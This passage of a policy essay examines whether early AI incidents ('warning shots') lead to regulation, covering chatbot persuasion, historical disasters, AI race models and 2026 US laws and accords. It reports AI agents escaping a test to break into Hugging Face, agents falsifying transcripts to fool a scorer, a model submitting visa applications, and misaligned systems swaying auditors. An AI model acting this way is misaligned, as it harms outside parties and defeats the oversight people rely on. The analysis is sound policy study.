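| The change lasts | Partial: about a seventh remained after 5–10 months |
| They act on it | Strong for petitions and small donations; untested for costly or illegal acts |
| Enough of them act to change a decision | One company reversed a decision for six months; no clear case in a legislature |
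| An AI system arranges all this for its own ends | No clear case; the agents in the Hugging Face breach worked on one another and left people alone |

Chatbots look like a weak way to influence policy through public opinion. They would have to persuade millions of people who mostly talk to them about other things, and the effects fade. Voters outside an experiment also hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them, as Vargiu and Nai point out. Opponents can also attack a chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Heavy use of AI has not made the public trust it either, since polls find widespread concern alongside record numbers of users. A company that wants to delay a law could more simply spend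 money on politics.

Recruiting helpers differs from mass persuasion because an AI system would need only a few. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would carry out a risky errand for a chatbot they loved. Among 10 million users, that makes 100 people, too few to sway an election but enough to rent a building, sign for deliveries and move equipment. This rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The experiments can't be used to estimate it because they report average effects on a few thousand people, and a rare devotee would hardly change the average. Small and fading effects are therefore good evidence against mass persuasion but almost no evidence about recruitment. The petition study adds to the concern, since AI was best at moving people who already agreed.

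Officials and safety researchers are another small audience, and talking to AI about AI is part of their job. In their 2026 paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach offers a mild example of how that might begin. The investigators warned that the model that did most of their analysis tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint. The contest with the debaters suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit how much a model may write to the people judging it. When the AI had to be brief, it lost its advantage over human experts, although the experts were still quite persuasive.

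Persuasion by AI is unlikely to stop a determined public from regulating AI. It could still matter where the public is indifferent and a few people make the decisions.

### A divided audience

Some people who worry about AI doubt that any warning can still reach the whole public. Different political groups follow different news and see different posts, so each group can now hear a different explanation of an event that might once have united a country. After the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, for example, the president and the governor blamed each other. People also worry about different things, from lost jobs to human extinction, so an event that alarms one group may mean little to another.

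This objection is more fundamental than the others because it applies to hacking and fraud as much as to persuasion. A divided public lacks the common knowledge that a fire alarm creates. Many people may be privately alarmed without knowing how many others agree.

AI-written comments could do harm even if they persuade nobody. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were talking to people. One Retraction Watch reader wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if such comments became common. That is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it also makes readers less likely to believe an honest engineer who posts a warning about their employer's AI.

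Division limits what a persuasive AI could achieve, because a message that suits one group may repel another. But passing a law usually requires broad agreement about what went wrong, so an AI could delay one by creating enough doubt to prevent that agreement. Doubt is hardest to create about events that people can check for themselves. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, drivers across the political spectrum queued for petrol and could see that the pumps were empty without relying on a news source.

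## When a warning changes policy: past disasters and models of a race

The petrol queues of 2021 come close to what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. He thought a new policy needs a problem that has the government's attention, a workable solution and a favourable political mood, all at the same time. A disaster can draw that attention overnight, but a solution may take experts years to work out, and by then the attention has usually moved on. A crisis therefore tends to favour remedies that somebody has already prepared.

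Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was loose enough to include a politician's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland made it more precise in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, as set out by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) in *During Disaster*, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm a particular place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible in the future, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have.

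AI-assisted fraud does not fit this definition because it is neither sudden nor rare. The Hugging Face breach fits better because it was unusual, its victim was easy to identify and it pointed to worse harm in future. But the news came out in stages, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the public heard anything.

Even a true focusing event may achieve little. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention and seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also warn against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned something, because many such laws only give more money to existing programmes. They cite research that single events tend not to create opportunities for change, which comes more often as experience of a problem builds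 up. That finding supports the hopeful argument, which relies on many small incidents rather than a single decisive one.

### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

Three international cases show how much the delay between a warning and a rule can vary.

| Warning | Delay | Rule | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | 5 months | Two treaties, on reporting nuclear accidents quickly and on helping the countries affected | They did not govern how countries build and run reactors |
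| Theory of ozone loss, 1974; discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | 13 years from the theory, 2 from the hole | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The first version only halved the use of the main chemicals, and some substitutes were strong greenhouse gases |
| SARS, 2003; Ebola, 2014; COVID-19, from late 2019 | More than 5 years from the first COVID-19 cases | World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | It has no enforcement powers, the United States stayed out, and it left the details of sharing pathogens for later |

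The Soviet government said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. It did not give a full account until late August. The treaties still followed within weeks of that account, partly because the fallout had crossed many borders and everyone could trace it to one reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency was also ready to act. It had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Creating a new forum during the Cold War would probably have taken years.

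The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down, had helped prepare the response to Chernobyl. Very little radiation escaped and no treaty followed, because other countries saw the accident as an American problem. But the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance, and after Chernobyl this became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. A warning that seems to have failed can therefore produce a remedy that people use after the next one. Having an institution ready does not guarantee a strong response, however. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the International Atomic Energy Agency produced only a voluntary action plan.

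The ozone case took much longer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The chemical industry held off most regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had begun organising negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had come to see substitutes as a business opportunity. DuPont's change of position removed the most powerful opponent of a treaty. Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol so that governments could tighten it later, and countries have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

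AI developers have no obvious equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont could stop selling one chemical and sell another, but the product AI companies want to sell is a more capable model. The closest equivalent would be ways of making AI safer that also made it more useful.

COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl but produced a slower and weaker agreement. The outbreak of SARS, a related disease, had led governments to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005, and Ebola had led mostly to calls for better preparation. WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and took more than three years to finish it. Meanwhile, rich countries competed for vaccines, and governments argued about whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory. Nobody could settle that question the way people had used instruments to identify the source of the fallout in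 1986.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it spread over months and experts had long expected something like it. It dominated the news and the agenda of Congress, but when they wrote, a year in, it had not yet produced learning that would help with the next disease. Harms from AI that build up gradually are likely to follow the same course.

All of these cases are famous, and people tend to remember the disasters that changed something. For example, 10 out of 100 disasters might lead to major reform. If historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, it will seem to their readers that half of all disasters lead to reform, when only a tenth do.

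A broader study suggests that this bias is a real problem. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy across 85 countries over eight years. Countries that had more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies, so a severe incident is clearly not enough by itself. An AI system that does something new might have more effect, because a government learns little from a flood in a country that often floods.

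### Whether a disaster is necessary

Some people who worry about AI think that governments could act without a disaster happening first. They consider comparisons with oil spills and reactors misleading, because the politicians who delayed in those cases were rarely risking their own lives. An AI catastrophe could kill political leaders along with everyone else, and they argue that leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. They point to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

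Recent events offer some support. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, nobody had yet suffered an attack by it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the announcement still pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Similarly, people knew about the ozone hole from measurements, and most who supported the treaty had not been noticeably harmed by the hole.

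The nuclear example is less encouraging than it seems, because governments responded to the danger by building the bomb. In 1945, the physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists warned in a petition that the cities of rival powers with uncontrolled nuclear weapons would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". *Are you really in a race?* quotes the petition and notes that early Cold War proposals for international control failed. Leaders can understand that a technology could kill them and still decide they need it before their enemies get it.

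Another objection is that people rarely change their minds because of an abstract prediction. They have to feel something, so a visible disaster may be necessary. But the event might not have to be real. The film *The China Syndrome*, about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. About 140,000 people left the area, although the accident released negligible radiation. The film and contradictory official statements both contributed to their fear, and the film had given people a way to understand the news. Detailed scenarios of AI going wrong could similarly help people understand news about AI.

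Other critics think that a disaster could make matters worse. It might convince governments and investors that AI is extremely powerful and that they should spend more on it. The strictest rules might also appear in the countries with the most careful developers, which would leave AI development to reckless developers elsewhere. And a disaster could be too large to work as a warning. If terrorists used AI to start a severe pandemic, governments might be too busy responding to it to regulate AI, while AI research continued in data centres that need few people.

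People also can't work out from fear alone which policy would help. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a disaster leads people to stop the race towards superhuman AI, it will be because many of them were already worried. This fits the history better than the idea that a shock alone makes people act sensibly. It also makes the argument about whether a disaster is necessary less important in practice, because people who expect one and people who hope to avoid one both need a policy ready.

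### Why a believed warning may not stop a race

Chernobyl's neighbours signed a treaty about reporting accidents without having to give up a commercial or military lead. AI developers might have to give up such a lead, and economists have built several models of how this affects warnings.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two rivals, each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. The rival that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

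- *V*: the value of the AI if it does what its makers intend
- *S*: the share of that value that goes to the follower
- *π*: the probability that the AI does what its makers intend
- *D*: the damage each rival suffers if it does not
- *I*: the leader's cost of deployment

The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both rivals equally. It therefore cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Deploying first is better whenever:

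(1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*

Suppose a successful AI would be worth $100 billion, and the follower would get 10% of that value. The AI has a 60% chance of working as intended and costs $10 billion to deploy. The table gives the expected payoffs for two estimates of the damage.

| Choice | Damage of $200 billion | Damage of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −$36 billion | −$356 billion |
| Let the rival deploy first | −$74 billion | −$394 billion |
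| Advantage of deploying first | $38 billion | $38 billion |

If a warning shot persuaded both rivals that the damage would be five times as bad as they had thought, each would still gain $38 billion by going first. In this example, a rival would race for any AI worth more than about $21 billion. To break even on average, the AI would have to be worth $167 billion at the lower estimate of damage and $759 billion at the higher one. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe widens it.

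This result depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy with the same risk. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than any payoff in the table. If a rival who sees the other hold back might also hold back, waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of that is above about 51% for damage of $200 billion, or about 10% for damage of $1,000 billion. A frightening warning can therefore matter a great deal, provided each side has some reason to expect the other to hold back.

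Tan discusses an earlier RAND model in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes rivals deciding whether to start a race, whereas the new one describes a race already under way. The two models therefore differ mostly in whether anyone can still influence a rival's choice.

A warning could also change *π*, the chance of success. Tan mostly treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but the Hugging Face breach was mainly evidence about whether AI systems do what their makers intend. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears if *π* falls from 60% to below 12.5%. One incident would probably not lower it that far, but this kind of evidence at least affects the decision.

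The result gets worse if developers consider themselves more careful than their rivals. A company that thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of working as intended, and its rival's only 50%, believes that going first would lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%. Avoiding that damage makes racing worth $20 billion more to the company at the lower damage estimate and $100 billion more at the higher one, so an alarming event would make it hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

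Two of Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer must hand over before deployment and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the example, the certain loss of more than $38 billion would remove the advantage of going first. The other is an agreement to share the gains, which would have the same effect if the follower received at least 42% of them. Both would be hard to arrange. Tan calculates that making a leader fully account for the harm to both sides would require a liability of twice the damage, and admits that nobody could put up that much money.

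The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also questionable. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the contest between the United States and China is a race. If a country that came second could still expect almost half of the benefits, it would have little reason to hurry under Tan's inequality.

Other models find excessive racing without this exact cancellation. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms race for artificial general intelligence even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off, as long as the market is large enough. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the period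 of fastest progress in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common limit on how much of their effort goes into research. These durations depend on the numbers Gan chose, but they show how much time a rule that applied to everyone might add. A safety audit would not slow the race in this model, because each company would still gain just as much from speed.

### Warnings that rivals distrust, or learn from

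The rivals in Tan's model believe what they hear about the danger, but real competitors may suspect a trick. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) reports in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this suspicion. In the model, two AI companies each have a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. A company that selects evidence to make a danger look as severe as possible can be less persuasive, because its rival learns to distrust what it shares.

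A simple example, with numbers that are not from the model, illustrates the problem. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and that a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real. If the company is honest and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger, its warning lifts the rival's estimate to 69%. If the company is known to exaggerate and would raise a false alarm 60% of the time, the same warning lifts the estimate to only 27%. A rival that acts only when its estimate is above 50% would respond to the honest company and ignore the other, even if both warnings were right.

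The remedy in the ICML model is for rivals to be close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the same example, suppose the rival runs its own test, which is four times as likely to give a positive result when the danger is real as when it is not. A positive result would raise its estimate from 27% to 60%, enough for it to act. This is a good argument for outside investigators and for tests that several companies can repeat. Companies that share only a summary of their findings are asking competitors to trust them when those competitors have the most to lose by doing so.

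The same model produces a result called a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. The companies fear losing their position, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high to be useful. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce a joint safety project. Better evidence alone would not solve this, because the trap comes from what the companies would give up by acting and their fear of falling behind.

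A warning can fail even when everyone believes it. In Ding's model, a company publishes solid proof that a dangerous capability exists. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the company is ahead and work faster to catch up.

Suppose that speeding up is worth $100 million to the competitor if the company is ahead and $20 million if it is not. Speeding up costs $40 million, and confirmation of the danger adds $20 million in expected accident losses. Before the confirmation, the competitor would speed up if it thought there was at least a 25% chance that the company was ahead. Afterwards, the chance has to be at least 50%. The danger makes the competitor more cautious, but if most such discoveries come from companies that are ahead, the confirmation also makes it more likely that the company is ahead, which can be enough to make the competitor speed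 up anyway.

Companies react quickly to news of progress elsewhere. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by others. That case involved mathematics, not safety, so it shows only that competitors pay attention to each other.

Ding's conclusions are more favourable to warnings than the title suggests. If a company's only reward for speaking up is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even after counting the competitor's acceleration, because the company would otherwise have kept quiet. Payments for reporting can undermine this result by encouraging warnings that do more harm than good. Companies with a valuable lead are also the most likely to stay silent, since they lose the most when competitors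 chase them. Confidentially warning a limited group of defenders could prompt less chasing than a public warning. All of this assumes that the competitor still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were too large, the same warning might make the competitor give up.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that progress. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did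 not ask any company to slow down yet.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

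The number is less impressive as a share of each lab's workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But many of the signatories run research or safety teams, and they publicly agreed with their fiercest competitors. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent, and in Tan's model one absent rival is enough to keep all the others racing.

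The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that this pressure rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Nolan reports that, according to experts, a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that applies the same rules to all of them at once and can verify a slowdown. Geoff Penington, another signatory at OpenAI, pointed out that competition law is another obstacle, since governments normally forbid competitors to agree to limit what they make. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios attributes about 40% of the US stock market's value to optimism about AI.

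A company can sometimes slow down alone, and the claim that none can is convenient for people who do not want to. After the breach, OpenAI paused part of its training without waiting for its competitors. But a company can pause for weeks to fix an obvious fault much more easily than it can pause for a year to deal with a danger that its rivals dispute, and the signatories were mainly concerned with the longer kind of pause.

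Their request addresses the assumption that Tan's result depends on. If each company could check that the others had slowed down, it would no longer have to assume that they would deploy anyway. Tan agrees that verification would help while everyone is far from deployment, because a leader that can see its rivals are years behind has time to be careful. Close to deployment, verification could make things worse, because a company that sees a rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the gains.

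People who worry about AI had mixed reactions. Kokotajlo became more optimistic that the world would choose a sensible course. Soares thought the statement was "softpedaling". He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, but who begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about how bad the danger was could still sign. In September, the sponsors of three state AI laws went further than the signatories. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to set up a pacing agreement themselves immediately.

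Kingdon's theory suggests that the signatories were right to ask for tools before anyone had agreed to use them. Countries took two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol, even though negotiations were already under way. The signatories said the tools for pacing AI did not exist in July 2026, so the people who wanted a slowdown had the public's attention after the breach but no finished plan to offer.

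## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The months after July 2026 are a test of whether early harm from AI leads to regulation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and hackers had tampered with water systems in several American states. By early December, the US government had an AI task force, six large companies had signed a safety agreement with the president, and members of Congress had written their toughest AI bills so far. But Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and the clearest new ban, in the European Union, covered fake nude images.

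Proposed laws, voluntary agreements and binding rules can all produce similar headlines, but only binding rules let a regulator or a court force a company to act. A proposed law has no legal force until a legislature passes it, and a company can break a voluntary agreement without legal penalty.

### Why OpenAI did not have to disclose the breach

No law required OpenAI to announce on July 21 that the agents were its own, Booth reported that week. California and New York had already passed laws on this kind of disclosure. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the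 RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
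- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

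The Hugging Face breach fits two of those descriptions, since the agents escaped from their test and attacked another company without supervision. But it injured nobody and did far too little damage to meet the financial threshold. That threshold is so high for a digital harm that a single fraud as large as all the AI-related losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025 would fall short.

The fourth kind of incident is less clear-cut because it does not require anyone to get hurt. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts, but mostly to fool an automated scorer. California would also have had to show that their deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

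The public might have learned very little even from a compulsory report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary announcement, a day after it contacted Hugging Face, was faster and far more informative than anything the law required.

SB 53 requires more of companies before an incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company uses it internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. OpenAI already had these duties in June, when its staff looked into the alert about the message board and let the test continue. The law required the company to write and follow a plan, but let it decide how demanding the plan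 should be.

### How the reporting rules became so weak

Both states considered broader rules before settling on these. California lawmakers amended SB 53 to limit some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an official State Assembly analysis.

New York's dispute was more public. In 2025, the state legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing their text with wording almost identical to SB 53, sources told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). According to City & State NY (2025), the two sides seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders got some of their provisions back. Hochul signed the original bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March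 27, 2026.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act got the fast reporting and enforcement they wanted. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new state office, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law. But the sponsors did not get the definition of catastrophic risk they wanted. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now use the same definition.

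Bores wrote after the breach that the legislature's version of the bill would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He blamed the change to the bill on lobbying by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z, among others. He was defending his own bill, but its wording supports his claim about disclosure. It covered cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm.

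There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, because officials might miss the few reports that mattered if developers had to report every small escape or broken rule. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", which shows how much outsiders do not know. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that the threshold was so high that only "the most grievous incidents" would be reported.

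The larger problem is that these laws mostly set their thresholds by damage. A warning shot by definition stops short of catastrophe, so a rule that applies only after dozens of injuries or a billion dollars of damage will miss most warnings. A rule based on a model's behaviour would catch more of them. It could cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside company's computers, however little it does there. In October the White House began planning something similar, a system to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

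### Congress before the midterm elections

The table lists the main federal measures and their status in early December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Executive order on government review of frontier models before release | In effect, but voluntary for companies |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Proposed, and since revised |
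| September | Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Proposed, not law |
| September 29 | White House accord with six AI companies | Agreed, not binding |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Official body at work; no stated penalties for companies that ignore it |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | Agreed, not binding |
| Early December | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Early December | MONITOR Act | Proposed |

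Governments began responding before the breach, when Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in April. By early June, President Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

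In the same week, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

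Two bills followed on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). That ability would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could already have stopped its agents in June but its staff did not recognise the danger.

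The FRONTIER Act addressed that weakness more directly. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, with heavier requirements for larger developers. Obernolte said that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

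By September, many groups wanted Congress to go further. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they urged the Senate to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers. The signatories included groups outside the AI safety field, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

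Senators had several competing ideas. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but neither was scheduled for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

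John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill for an AI kill switch that companies, not the government, would have controlled. He planned to pass his bill quickly by asking the Senate for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. But he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. His bill has not become law.

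The House had made more progress, with 11 AI bills clearing committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, described mounting pressure to act but little agreement on what to do. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had Congress's attention, but no solution had enough support among members.

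Some bills targeted people who misuse AI. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would prohibit using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists it as introduced but not passed. Targeting fraudsters makes sense for fraud, but the ban would do nothing about an AI system that breaks into a company without being told to.

### The White House accord and the task force

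While Congress argued, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on AI safety on September 29. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a set of promises without dates or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding", which is more accurate.

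Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Two other officials share the leadership. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

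The task force had a case to deal with almost immediately, because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This lends some support to the hopeful argument, because an official body now existed to receive the next warning.

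It is doubtful that the task force's message is legally binding. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) described incident reporting as newly mandatory but noted that the administration had named no penalties. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

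In November, the task force said that regulators should be lenient for at least 12 months with organisations that suffer AI-powered cyberattacks, so that victims would not be afraid to report them. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, thinks this makes sense in the short term, since it would be perverse to punish a company for defences that were good enough a year earlier. He also wants policies that push organisations to adapt. Better reporting could reveal attacks that now go unrecorded, although victims still may not know whether AI was involved.

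The accord acquired its first dates on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to do the following:

- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By December 31, announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
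- By January 31, aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These controls target misalignment as well as misuse. The White House wants them to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The incident at Hugging Face fits that description of unexpected access.

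The promises are loose, however. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and still be arguing over access to its records in the spring. The board committees need only "aim" to meet. In their September letter, the campaign groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

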